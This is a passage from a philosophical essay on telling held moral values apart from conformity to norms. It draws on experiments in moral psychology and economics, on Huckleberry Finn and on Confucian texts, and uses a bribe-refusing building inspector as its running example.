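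*Temptation and Virtue* tested this explanation on 328 adults. When the untempted person disliked the alternative, 63% of participants praised the tempted person more, compared with 53% when the story didn't mention any such dislike. The kind of temptation mattered more. In a further study with 310 adults, participants praised the untempted person more when the temptation was to harm others. When the temptation only threatened the person's own goals, as when someone would rather watch television, praise did not reliably differ. This pattern fits Foot's view, because wanting to take somebody's wallet is a defect in honesty, while wanting to watch television isn't a moral defect.

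In another of these studies, 141 adults read about people who did right or wrong, with or without inner conflict, and rated how moral they were on a seven-point scale. Doing wrong lowered the ratings by almost three points, whereas conflict barely affected the ratings of people who did right. Participants also rated how much each person valued the relevant virtue, and these ratings closely followed the morality ratings. So observers seem to infer what people value mostly from what they do. That is reasonable when people behave differently, but it doesn't help in an honest office where everyone refuses to do wrong.

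### What speed reveals

Observers seldom see a struggle directly, but they can see that someone took a long time to answer. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) told 119 people about Justin and Nate, who had each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly what to do, while Nate decided only after long deliberation. Participants thought Justin had the better character if both men handed in their wallets, but the worse character if both kept the money.

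In a second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, who is struggling to support two children. Her wealthy employer takes a suspicious interest in her son and offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. She answers after either three seconds or three days. Students judged her more harshly for accepting quickly than slowly. A quick refusal improved their opinion of her only slightly, and that difference could be due to chance. They also inferred that if she refused quickly, she must want to protect her son much more than she wants the money.

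The story makes that inference reasonable, because Pamela has no other obvious motive for refusing. An inspector has several, and we can't tell from speed which of them is strong. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this problem in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*. They had 25 people each make 70 choices between a more selfish and a more generous way of dividing money with somebody else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds on average and generous ones 3.1, which might suggest that selfishness comes naturally and generosity takes thought.

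But participants chose the selfish option 64% of the time, so the experiment included more choices where they clearly preferred the selfish option than choices where they clearly preferred the generous one. People who usually chose selfishly were slow when they were generous, and those who usually chose generously were slow when they were selfish. Krajbich and colleagues estimated how strongly each person preferred one option to the other in each choice. Once they accounted for this, generous and selfish choices took equally long. People slowed down when they liked the two options about equally.

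They then repeated a well-known experiment in which people who contributed to a common fund more quickly also gave more. By changing how much a contribution cost the contributor, they could reproduce that result, make it disappear or reverse it. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, similarly found that people took longer to give an intermediate amount than to give a lot or very little.

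The earlier bribery example shows how quick decisions can mislead someone trying to tell held values from conformity. Suppose the bribe is worth 40. A holder who values honest inspection at 60 and reputation at 50 prefers refusing by a margin of 70. A conformer who is terrified of disgrace and values reputation at 150 prefers refusing by 110. If larger margins produce quicker decisions, the conformer refuses sooner than the holder, who cares about the tenants. If nobody could ever find out, reputation wouldn't count and the holder's margin would fall to 20. She would then refuse more slowly, and an observer who treated quick refusals as a sign of held values would be more inclined to doubt hers.

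People can also decide quickly for show. Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested this in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). Participants could help another person at a cost to themselves, and choose whether to check the exact cost first. They were more likely to help without checking when other people would know whether they had checked. Those people then entrusted more money to participants who had helped without checking, and were right to, because participants who hadn't checked returned more of it. A second experiment, which measured how long participants considered the cost, gave similar results.

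These experiments are better evidence than the stories about wallets, because real people acted and the experimenters could check whether they deserved the trust. People who readily helped without calculating were more trustworthy, even though they did so partly to impress. But returning money is also what others expect, so the experiments can't show whether the trustworthy participants cared about fairness or had absorbed a norm of returning money.

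### People who find it easy

Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 Americans for *Some Do Care* (1992), all nominated by others as moral exemplars. Many had spent decades working for civil rights or for the poor. Most said they had felt little doubt about what to do, and did not describe a life of inner struggle. They denied being brave and often said they had had no choice. Some wartime rescuers said the same, and Frankfurt's idea of volitional necessity would lead us to expect it. Colby and Damon concluded that the exemplars' moral and personal aims had become the same.

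One of the exemplars was Virginia Durr, a white woman from Alabama who became a campaigner against segregation. As a student at Wellesley College in the 1920s, she objected when the college expected her to eat at the same table as a black student. The college told her to accept this or leave, and she stayed because she was enjoying her time there. Her first step away from segregation was therefore to comply publicly with a rule she disliked. This supports Aristotle's view that difficulty belongs to the early stages. Someone who watched her at dinner then would have learned very little about the views she later held.

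Colby and Damon also gave the exemplars a standard test of moral reasoning. About half scored at what the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg called the conventional level, where people justify their judgements by appealing to social expectations and order. If we relied on their arguments about the test's invented dilemmas, we might mistake some of them for conformists.

The interviews suggest that ease is common among people who hold a value deeply. They don't show that it is uncommon among conformers, because Colby and Damon had no comparison group of conventionally well-behaved people. Such people might also have said they never thought of doing otherwise. The exemplars were looking back over long careers, and may have forgotten how hard some decisions were.

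### Huckleberry Finn

A struggle is hardest to interpret when the agent misunderstands it. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As Jim gets closer to freedom, Huck's conscience torments him because he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never harmed him, of what he regards as her property. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed men stop him and ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for being weak.

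In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Jonathan Bennett describes this scene as a conflict between Huck's sympathy and a bad morality, in which every argument Huck can think of supports the morality. Bennett treats the sympathy as a feeling, not a moral judgement, and thinks people should use such feelings to check their principles. He contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who praised SS officers for having seen heaps of corpses and remained "decent". Himmler expected them to overcome their sympathy for the sake of what they regarded as duty. If overcoming a contrary desire showed that someone held a moral value, officers who did this would count as holding one too.

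Huck believes that he ought to report Jim and that he is too weak to do it. On Arpaly's reading, he is acting on a concern that he holds, while his conscience reflects the norms of his town. During their weeks on the raft, Huck has listened to Jim's hopes and fears and has come to see him as a person much like himself, although he could never put this into a principle. What stops him from reporting Jim is therefore close to what makes reporting him wrong. An observer who accepted Huck's own description would instead conclude that he holds the moral value of respecting property but fails to live up to it.

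The novel supports this reading of his conscience. When Huck later reconsiders giving Jim up, he imagines the story getting around and how ashamed he would be to meet anyone from home. He fears disapproval, and he has absorbed a rule whose purpose he knows only from what people have told him.

The novel gives less clear evidence about his sympathy. Huck plays a cruel trick on Jim, sees how much it has hurt him, and apologises, which would be odd if he were only squeamish about handing someone over. But he also tells a woman he has just met about an invented steamboat accident, saying that nobody was hurt but a black man was killed. He is playing a part, so he may not mean it. If he does, his concern may not extend beyond Jim. In that case he is a loyal friend who doesn't yet object to slavery, and Arpaly could credit him only with a narrower concern. Either way, he isn't conforming when he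 protects Jim, since everyone whose opinion he fears would want him to hand Jim over.

So a struggle is evidence that the agent has at least two motives, but her feeling that one of them is her conscience doesn't show that it is the moral one. If the inspector hesitates for two days over a staircase and then fails it, each row of the table would explain her hesitation.

| What moves her to fail the staircase | What moves her to pass it | What the struggle is between |
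|---|---|---|
| Concern for the tenants | The landlord's money | A held value and self-interest |
| Fear of her colleagues | The landlord's money | Conformity and self-interest |
| Concern for the tenants | Fear of a corrupt director | A held value and conformity |
| An absorbed rule about permits | Pity for a family who would lose their home | An absorbed norm and a concern for others |

Watching her for longer during those two days wouldn't separate these cases, and neither would asking her which side felt like duty.

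## Reliability as a sign

If the inspector has never taken a bribe in twenty years, her colleagues will call her reliable. "Reliable" can mean three things, and her record doesn't support them equally, so her colleagues may be wrong to take it as proof that she cares about the tenants.

A person's honesty can be reliable in three ways. It is stable if she does the same thing whenever the same situation recurs, such as sending back a contractor's hamper every Christmas. It is consistent if she is honest in situations that have little in common, so that she also declares all her income and admits her mistakes to her husband. It is robust if she would stay honest in situations that may never arise, for example if all her colleagues started taking money. Observing her over twenty Christmases is enough to establish stability. Establishing consistency requires observing her in more varied situations,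 and nobody can observe robustness directly, because it concerns what she would do.

### Honesty in situations that never arise

In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that virtue requires robustness. An honest person tells you the truth, but so does an opportunist when it suits him. To enjoy someone's honesty, Pettit argues, you need her to be disposed to tell you the truth even if circumstances were different. He makes the same point about love in *Restating the claims* (2018), using an example from Oscar Wilde's comedy about a man whose name matters too much to his fiancée. Someone who would stop caring for you if you had a name she disliked doesn't love you now, however unlikely you are to change your name.

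The reliability requirement has limits. An honest person may stay silent or even lie when another reason outweighs honesty, and we don't blame her for failing to be honest when something has taken away her capacity to act on her reasons.

Pettit thinks very improbable situations count because we want security against other people's choices, not just a lower chance of harm. We only want to make infection with a virus less likely, so we are happy to be vaccinated. But we are glad that the law protects us even from people who wish us well, because otherwise we would depend on their continued goodwill. Someone who acts out of honesty doesn't work out on each occasion whether a lie would benefit her, so the people she deals with are less exposed to the result of that calculation.

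Benjamin Ferguson objects that we value such dispositions because they make good treatment more likely. If he is right, tenants have little reason to care what the inspector would do in a one-in-a-million situation. But those situations still matter to anyone asking about her motive, because saying that she holds a value implies something about what she would do if nobody expected it of her.

Most situations we could imagine don't help us tell held values from conformity. An inspector who fears contempt would still refuse if the contractor were taller or the staircase were in another street, and so would one who cares about the tenants. Pettit himself notes that social norms usually support dispositions such as honesty, since people who breach the norms lose others' good opinion. This makes tenants safer, but it also means fear of contempt could keep an inspector honest in a very wide range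 of circumstances. To tell her apart from a colleague who cares about the tenants, we would need situations where dishonesty drew no contempt or where refusing did.

### Schoolchildren with a chance to cheat

If honesty has to hold in hypothetical situations, it should at least hold in the ones people actually face. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this on American schoolchildren. The usual figure for their sample is about 11,000, although *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism* gives it as over 8,000. The children had opportunities to copy or peep during specially made tests, to exaggerate athletic results they had recorded alone, and to keep money that wasn't theirs. In some tests, the researchers collected the children's papers, secretly noted the answers, and returned the papers with a key so the children could mark their own work. The researchers could then see who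 had changed an answer.

Few children were consistently honest or dishonest. The correlation between one honesty test and another averaged about 0.23. Suppose Tom behaves more honestly than Will in one test. At that correlation, the chance that he will do so again in the next test is under 60%, as the philosopher John Doris (1998) notes in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*. People whom psychologists asked to estimate this chance typically said about 80%.

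Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but depends on the situation. One weakness of their method is that they decided which acts counted as dishonest. A boy might think it wrong to take a coin but fair to peep during a pointless puzzle, and his conduct would then be consistent by his own standards. Rachana Kamtekar makes this point more generally in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), which describes character as a more or less integrated set of desires, beliefs and goals. An outsider who doesn't know a person's goals may see inconsistency where there is none. This is a fair warning, but almost anyone could use it to excuse their conduct afterwards. The boy's explanation would be more convincing if he had said before the test that he thought peeping was fair.

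### Doris and Harman

Gilbert Harman and Doris used this research, along with later experiments, to attack the idea that most people have virtues. They argued that if most people were honest or compassionate in the traditional sense, systematic observation would show them acting that way across a wide variety of situations. It doesn't, so they concluded that most people lack these virtues. Harman went further and suggested that there may be no such thing as character.

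Doris accepts that people have stable "local traits", which produce the same conduct whenever much the same situation recurs. A review of his 2002 book *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Henry, who might be reliably honest at work but not at home or with his friends.

The later experiments are mostly about helping. In one from 1973, students at a theological seminary walked past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who believed they were early for an appointment, 63% helped him, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. In another well-known study, people who had just found a coin in a phone booth were far more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) mentions problems replicating it.

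In a third experiment, participants heard a crash in the next room and a woman crying out in pain. Of those who were alone, 70% offered help, compared with only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. According to Doris's chapter *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, those who didn't help said they had been unsure what had happened or had decided it wasn't serious, which suggests informational influence. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver suspect that people in such situations also fear embarrassment. Either way, one passive stranger was enough to stop most people from doing what they would probably have done alone. We can't conclude that they didn't care about the woman, but many of them may have cared too little, or too uncertainly, to act differently from the person beside them.

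Many defenders of Aristotle reply that he never thought virtue was common, so they can accept that most people lack it. Anyone who gives this reply should also think it less likely from the start that a particular inspector is virtuous, and will need stronger signs to conclude that she is. But someone can hold a value without having an Aristotelian virtue, since she may hold it too weakly to refuse a large bribe.

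Van den Berg (2023) concludes in *Moral Values, Behaviour, and the Self* that people's general moral values are poor predictors of concrete moral behaviour, including aggressive driving. This weak link also makes it hard to infer people's values from their conduct.

### What adding up observations rescues

Personality psychologists such as Seymour Epstein replied to the situationists that correlations between single acts are bound to be low. A single act depends partly on mood, haste and luck, like the answer to a single exam question. When we average many acts, these influences tend to cancel out. If any two acts correlate at r, then the average of k acts correlates with the average of another k acts at

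kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.2 and ten observations, it gives 2/2.8, or about 0.71. J. Philippe Rushton and colleagues made the same point in 1983 with Hartshorne and May's own data. Single tests of helpfulness correlated with each other at only about 0.2, but five tests combined correlated at about 0.6 with the children's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates.

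Averages help much less in predicting a single act. On the same assumptions, the correlation between the average of k acts and one further act is the square root of the product of r and the Spearman-Brown figure.

| Acts observed | Correlation with the average of as many further acts | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.45 |

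Even unlimited observation of the inspector would account for only about 20% of the variation in single acts, because 0.45 squared is about 0.2. Doris quotes Epstein's admission that predicting particular behaviour in a particular situation is "usually hopeless". A city choosing between two inspectors should still compare their records, since the one with the better average will probably continue to have it. But those records are less useful to a family living above a rotten staircase, because their safety depends on a single inspection.

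We also can't learn why an inspector is honest by averaging her behavior. Averaging removes what varies from one occasion to the next and leaves what stays the same. Her concern for the tenants and her dread of her colleagues' contempt may both last for decades, so averaging a thousand of her inspections would give us a very accurate measure of only their combined effect.

### A steady person or a steady setting

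Maria Merritt argued in *Virtue Ethics and Situationist Personality Psychology* (2000) that steady conduct may depend on a steady social setting. She thinks people's good dispositions often need continuing support from their relationships and institutions, whereas Aristotle expected a virtuous person's character to sustain itself. In her view, dispositions that need this support can still be admirable. Doris similarly notes that people help their friends and families much more dependably than they help strangers, and he attributes this largely to the relationships, which supply affection and the expectation of help in return.

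So if the inspector has spent thirty years in one honest office, her steadiness may come from the office. That alone doesn't make her a conformer, because people can depend on their setting in different ways. Two inspectors might move from the honest office to a corrupt one. The first takes a bribe within a week. The second refuses for five years, grows lonely and discouraged, gradually stops caring about staircases, and then starts taking money too. Both relied on the old office to keep them honest, but the second went on refusing long after her colleagues had stopped expecting it, so she must have been guided by something of her own. Pettit allows that a disposition can make someone's conduct secure at a given time without lasting, and on his view the second inspector could have been fully honest until she lost interest.

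Confucius used the name "village worthy" for a person whose goodness consists entirely in suiting his setting. In book 17 of the *Analects*, he calls this person a thief of virtue, but doesn't explain why. Mencius, who lived more than a century later, explains it in book 7B of the *Mencius*. The village worthy seems loyal, trustworthy and upright. Everyone likes him, and he believes that he is in the right. Critics can find nothing to point to, because he agrees with current custom. Mencius reports that Confucius hated things that resemble what they are not, such as weeds that might pass for young grain.

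In the same passage, Mencius says that Confucius preferred two kinds of people with worse records. If he couldn't find companions who kept to the middle way, he would take the wildly ambitious, who talk about the ancient sages but don't live up to them, or else the fastidious, who at least refuse to do anything they think is dirty. An ambitious man who keeps falling short of the sages may be measuring himself against something besides village opinion, or he may just enjoy talking about them.

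Book 13 of the *Analects* offers a more practical check. A disciple asks about a man whom everyone in his village likes. Confucius says that this isn't enough, and that it would be better if the good villagers liked him and the bad ones disliked him. By this standard, we would learn more about the inspector from builders' complaints than from her colleagues' praise, as long as we knew independently which builders cut corners.

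### About as good as everyone else

In a study published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the conduct of ethics professors with that of other philosophers and professors in other departments. They asked about things like voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, giving blood and donating to charity, and checked some of the answers against observed behaviour. On the whole, the ethicists behaved no better than the others.

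About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and Schwitzgebel and Rust found no clear difference from the other groups. These figures don't show that any individual was a hypocrite, since the 37% could in principle all be ethicists who saw nothing wrong with eating meat. But if motives follow moral judgements as closely as Smith says they do in good and strong-willed people, we would expect such a large difference in opinion to produce a larger difference in what the groups ate.

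Schwitzgebel's explanation in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2019) is that most people aim to be about as good as their peers rather than good by some absolute standard. An ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may conclude that she and her friends are all somewhat worse than she had supposed. She is still about as good as they are, so she keeps eating meat.

Such a person may care about animals for their own sake and let her peers decide only how much she gives up for them, as the blogger who pledged 10% of his income did with charity, so she isn't simply a conformer. But her conduct will look steady from year to year as long as her peers' conduct does, and she will probably slip if they do. The meat survey can't establish that the ethicists behaved this way. They may simply like meat and be weak-willed, or their professional opinions may never have engaged their feelings.

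In *The Conceptual and Methodological Challenges of Developing a Moralometer* (2025), Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Jessie Sun conclude that an accurate measure of a person's overall moral character, which might avoid these difficulties, is probably infeasible. They consider instruments based on what people report about themselves, what others report about them, how they behave, or how their bodies respond.

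Part of the difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as good and how much weight each part gets. If researchers set the criteria in advance, the score depends on their moral theory, including how much generosity they think makes up for a broken promise. If raters use their own criteria, two inspectors may get the same score for quite different things.

The village worthy would also get an excellent score, because he thinks well of himself, his neighbours speak highly of him, and nobody can fault his behaviour. Sun and Schwitzgebel think that researchers may still draw conclusions about particular traits or about someone's moral reputation, but the village worthy's good reputation doesn't show whether he holds moral values or only conforms to norms.

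### When a good record is evidence

Doris argues in *Character and Consistency*, another chapter of his book, that conduct is good evidence of a trait only if some of the situations in which it occurs are what he calls diagnostic, meaning unfavourable enough to the conduct that the situation alone doesn't explain it. For example, if someone is sociable at parties where nearly everyone is sociable, we have little evidence that she is outgoing.

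To separate held values from conformity, we need a situation where following the norm and following the value lead to different acts. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because even when a large bribe makes honesty difficult, a conformer will still refuse it if the norm is strong enough.

A spotless record is weak evidence without such a situation, as some invented percentages show. Suppose inspectors who hold the value refuse 98% of bribes, and an observer starts with a 50% probability that this inspector is one of them. The inspector then refuses a hundred bribes in a row. If conformers refuse 97% of bribes, and each refusal is independent of the others, the probability rises to 74%. But if conformers are terrified of disgrace and refuse 99%, the same record lowers it to 27%. Nobody knows such rates to within a percentage point, so the observer can't tell whether the record counts for or against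 the inspector. One refusal would be better evidence than all hundred if most people in her office took bribes.

This is also why consistency is usually better evidence than stability. Different settings tend to have different norms, so someone who is honest in many of them has probably been honest in a few where nobody expected it. Suppose the inspector belongs to a sailing club whose members all pad their expense claims. If she claims only what she spent, that is better evidence that she values honesty than another year of refusing hampers would be.

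If she pads her claims like everyone else, she has a local trait of the kind Doris describes, but we can still ask what her lapses depend on. Someone who holds the value weakly should lapse when the temptation is strong, for instance in a month when she is short of money, whatever the other members do. A conformer's lapses should depend on what the people around her do. She would pad her claims just as readily when she had plenty of money, and stop if she joined a club where people didn't pad theirs.

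## What people do when no one can see

A conformer's honesty depends on the people around her, so it should weaken when they can't find out what she does. To test this, an observer keeps the moral stakes the same, removes the audience or the penalty, and measures how much good conduct remains. Suppose 90 out of 100 inspectors send back a gift hamper that arrives at the office, but only 60 out of 100 send back one that arrives at their homes. The hamper could bias them equally in either place, so the drop of 30 is an estimate of how many inspectors return it because their colleagues can see.

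This estimate is a minimum, because some people behave better when they are alone. An inspector might keep a hamper at the office so that nobody thinks she is self-righteous, but send the same hamper back if it came to her home. If x inspectors return hampers only when someone can see and y only when nobody can, the drop is x − y rather than x. The drop also describes the whole group, so an observer still wouldn't know which of the 90 would have kept a hamper at home.

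In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon imagines an extreme version of this test. A shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to murder the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that just and unjust people would act alike with such a ring. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, point out that invisibility gave Gyges more than anonymity would have. If people had cursed the unknown man behind a series of crimes, Gyges would have known they meant him, and this might have held him back.

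### Paying to leave unseen

Economists often measure generosity with the dictator game. One participant, the dictator, divides some money with an anonymous receiver, who has to accept whatever she gives him. Dictators give away 20 to 30% on average. The receiver can't repay or punish them, so many researchers took these gifts as evidence that dictators care about the receiver's welfare. Dana and colleagues suspected that many dictators were only giving what they thought the receiver expected.

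Experimenters asked 40 students to divide $10 between themselves and a receiver. After each student had chosen a gift, but before the receiver knew anything about the game, the experimenters offered the student $9 to leave. The receiver would then get nothing and never learn about the game. A selfish student could do better by staying and keeping all $10, and a generous one could stay, keep $9 and give the receiver $1. Yet 11 of the 40 took the $9 and left.

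In a second experiment, 9 of 21 dictators accepted the same offer. Another 24 played a private version, which differed in that the receiver would never hear about the game and would get any gift as an unexplained extra payment. Only one of them paid to leave. Disliking having to choose, or thinking the experimenters wanted them to leave, wouldn't explain this difference, because both motives would apply equally to the private game.

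Across the two standard games, 17 of the 43 dictators who had first decided to give something withdrew their gifts by leaving. But in the private game, 13 of the 24 dictators still gave money to a recipient who would never know where it came from. All 24 gave an average of $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the standard game run alongside the private one, a difference that could be due to chance in such small groups.

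Dana and colleagues suggest a simple model of a dictator who leaves. Each dollar of difference between her gift and what she thinks the receiver expects is as bad for her as losing α dollars. If she thinks he expects $5, keeping all $10 is worth 10 − 5α dollars to her. Leaving is worth $9, because a receiver who doesn't know about the game expects nothing from it. So she prefers leaving to keeping everything if α is more than 0.2, even if she doesn't care about the receiver.

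A dictator who cares about the receiver may also leave. Suppose α is 0.5 and each dollar the receiver gets is worth 60 cents to the dictator. Giving $5 is worth 5 + 3 = 8 to her, keeping everything is worth 7.5, and leaving is worth 9. She will give half the money if she has to play, but she will pay to leave if she can. In this example, she would leave unless the receiver's dollar was worth at least 80 cents to her, so her leaving only puts an upper limit on how much she cares.

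People can also avoid a request before anyone makes it. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment by Samuel Gaertner in which white Americans got what seemed to be a wrong-number call from a man whose accent suggested he was black. If they stayed on the line, he said he had used his last dime and asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could. An observer who counted only the calls in which he made his request would have overestimated how much the liberals wanted to help.

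The audience doesn't always want generosity, either. Some of the students in Dana and colleagues' experiment said afterwards that others expected a dictator to keep all $10, and that a dictator ought to. So a dictator who kept everything might have been conforming too.

### Choosing not to know

A dictator who leaves the game conceals it from the receiver, but a dictator can also avoid learning how her choice affects the receiver. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, reports the experiment on ignorance that Bénabou and Tirole describe. Participants chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In one version, A gave another person $1 and B gave that person $5, while in the other version these amounts were reversed. Participants didn't know which version they were playing, but could find out by clicking a button.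 *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (2025), by Grossman and Hua, reports that 44% chose without finding out.

Someone who cared enough about the other person to give up a dollar would have a good reason to click, since clicking was free and might change her choice. Dana, Weber and Kuang also found that people chose less generously when they could avoid learning the consequences of their choice than when they knew them. They concluded that many people who are fair when others can see "intrinsically dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or others".

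Later experiments support the basic result. Linh Vu and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in the meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice* (2023). They found that 40% of people avoided information they could easily have obtained, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. Grossman and Hua add that the effect varies widely between studies and that some experiments, including several with Norwegian participants, found no effect.

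Fewer than 40% of people may be avoiding the information to protect a flattering picture of themselves. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) added a condition in which the larger or smaller payment went to a third person instead of the participant. Participants in this condition gained nothing from option A, so they needed no excuse for choosing it. Across six studies, 62 to 73% of people didn't look in the original game, and 41 to 56% didn't look in the new condition. By this measure, concern about their image accounts for only 14 to 34% of the cases in which people didn't look. Much of the rest may come from inattention, confusion or laziness. In one study, 65% of people avoided the information when they could simply pick A or B, but only 21% did when they first had to say whether they wanted it.

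Laziness may therefore explain why the inspector leaves her accident reports unread, but knowing when she does read them could help rule it out. Grossman and Hua report that people are much more willing to look when ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice. If the inspector signs the certificate without opening the reports and then reads them that evening, she had the time and curiosity to read them before she signed.

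### Batson's coin and mirror

The psychologist Daniel Batson used a coin to find out whether people want to be fair or only to look fair. *Moral Hypocrisy* (Batson and Collins, 2011) defines moral integrity as the ultimate goal of being moral, and moral hypocrisy as the goal of appearing moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifice that being moral requires. An inspector with integrity in this sense wants to do what is right, which is one of the two concerns that can make up a held value.

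For *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), Batson and colleagues asked each participant to divide two tasks between herself and another participant. One task gave a chance of winning a prize, and the other was dull. The other participant would think chance had decided who did which task. In the first study, where the experimenters didn't mention morality, 16 of 20 people took the better task, and only one of them said afterwards that this was moral. In another study, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 people did, and nine of those ten took the better task.

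With a fair coin, at least nine of ten people would win only about 1% of the time. We would expect about five wins, so about four of the five losers probably ignored the result. An observer who saw only the final assignments couldn't tell these four from the honest winners.

Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, tested less damning explanations. They found no support for the idea that people ignored the coin because they weren't thinking about social standards. People who cheated on the flip rated their way of deciding as more moral (an average of 5.56 on a nine-point scale) than people who took the better task without flipping rated theirs (3.89). Flipping the coin, even though they didn't abide by it, apparently made them feel better about an unfair result.

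In *Moral masquerades* (2008), Batson says these experiments found little evidence of moral integrity and considerable evidence of hypocrisy. The philosopher Maureen Sie (2015) disputes the conclusion that people care only about appearing moral. She thinks the results are better evidence that people care so much about morality that they deceive themselves about their motives or misjudge what a situation requires.

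An experiment with a mirror gives her some support. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways people might seem moral to themselves while behaving badly. They might see their conduct as better than it was, or they might avoid comparing it with their standards. A mirror makes the comparison harder to avoid because it draws people's attention to themselves. When participants flipped the coin in front of one, only about half took the better task, as would be expected from honest flips.

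The groups were small, but this result is hard to explain if the participants didn't care about fairness at all. The mirror didn't let anyone else see what they did, so it could only have affected them by reminding them of a standard they already accepted, or perhaps by making them feel watched. But if their concern for fairness disappeared when the mirror was removed, it was weak.

Other experiments suggest that some hypocrites know they are being hypocritical. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* describes three studies with 256 participants, who were willing to let a coin flip determine how much money they received only if they could fudge the result. They wanted the coin because it would make them look fair without forcing them to be fair. In two of the studies, hypocrisy was associated with valuing conformity.

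### Pictures of eyes

For about a decade, some psychologists thought that a picture of eyes could make people behave as if they were being watched. In 2006, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported an experiment in a university coffee room where people paid for their drinks through an honesty box. The price notice had a picture of eyes above it in some weeks and a picture of flowers in others. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes.

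In 2017, however, Stefanie Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses of experiments on artificial signs of surveillance, mostly pictures of eyes. They found no reliable effect on how much people gave or on whether they gave anything. The coffee-room experiment took place in a single department over ten weeks, so its large effect may have been due to chance.

Real observers can still affect how people behave. The Princeton students who pressed keys for charity worked much harder when they had to announce their results to the room. A person who behaves the same way with and without a poster of eyes hasn't shown that she acts independently of norms, because she probably never took the poster for an audience.

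### Obeying a pointless rule alone

An inspector who has only absorbed a rule may also behave well in private. The best evidence of how common this is comes from *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), which reports online experiments with 14,034 people. In the basic version, a participant moved a circle to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. She started with a dollar and lost five cents every second. She read in the instructions that she would earn most by going as fast as possible, and also that "The rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green". The light took 12 seconds to change.

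Participants were anonymous and alone, nobody punished them for going through the red light, and doing so harmed no one. Even so, 70% waited. When Gächter and colleagues made participants answer questions beforehand about how much each choice would pay, 58% waited. In another version, they replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross to remove any association with road safety, and 60% waited.

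Some of these people were responding to what they thought others did or expected. Gächter and colleagues asked separate groups what they would do if various proportions of other participants broke the rule to wait, or disapproved of breaking it. About 23% said they would wait in every case, and about 30% would wait only if enough others complied or disapproved of breaking the rule. Nearly 80% of onlookers thought most people would consider waiting "very socially appropriate", even though it helped no one. So even a person who follows a pointless rule when alone may be conforming to other people's expectations.

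Gächter and colleagues then gave some participants a moral reason to wait by provisionally donating a dollar to the Red Cross and cancelling the donation if the participant broke the rule. In two further versions, rule-breakers also risked losing all their earnings from the task.

| Version of the task | Share who waited | Share who would wait whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 55% | 27% |
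| Breaking the rule cancels a donation | 61% | 39% |
| Donation, and a 10% chance of losing earnings | 62% | 41% |
| Donation, and a 90% chance of losing earnings | 78% | 57% |

When waiting protected a donation to charity, 61% of people waited, even though it lost them money, they were alone and no one would have punished them for not waiting. But 55% waited when there was no donation to protect, so the 61% figure is not a good measure of how many people cared about the charity. The donation did make more people willing to wait regardless of what others did, so it probably mattered to some who would have waited without it.

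These experiments have limits. Most participants were American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The experimenters set the rule themselves, so some participants may have been obeying an authority. Waiting also cost each participant less than a dollar, and people who follow a pointless rule at that price may not follow one that costs them a month's wages. But the results make it likely that many people who behave well in private are following a rule.

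An observer has to remove both the audience and the rule's purpose to tell such people from those who hold the value. The empty building due for demolition can therefore test the inspector's conduct as well as her guilt. Suppose her office requires her to test every joist by hand, even there. We would expect the following if she had only one motive.

| Situation | Cares about the tenants | Fears disapproval | Follows an absorbed rule |
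|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied building, supervisor present | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| Occupied building, alone | Tests | Skips | Tests |
| Condemned building, supervisor present | Skips | Tests | Tests |
| Condemned building, alone | Skips | Skips | Tests |

An inspector who tests the joists when she is alone in an occupied building could be acting out of concern for the tenants or following the rule. It would help to watch her alone in a condemned building too, where there are no tenants to protect. If she skips the joists there, she may have tested the others because she cares about the tenants. Real inspectors have mixed motives, so an observer would have to compare how carefully they work in each building.

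### Suspected and imagined audiences

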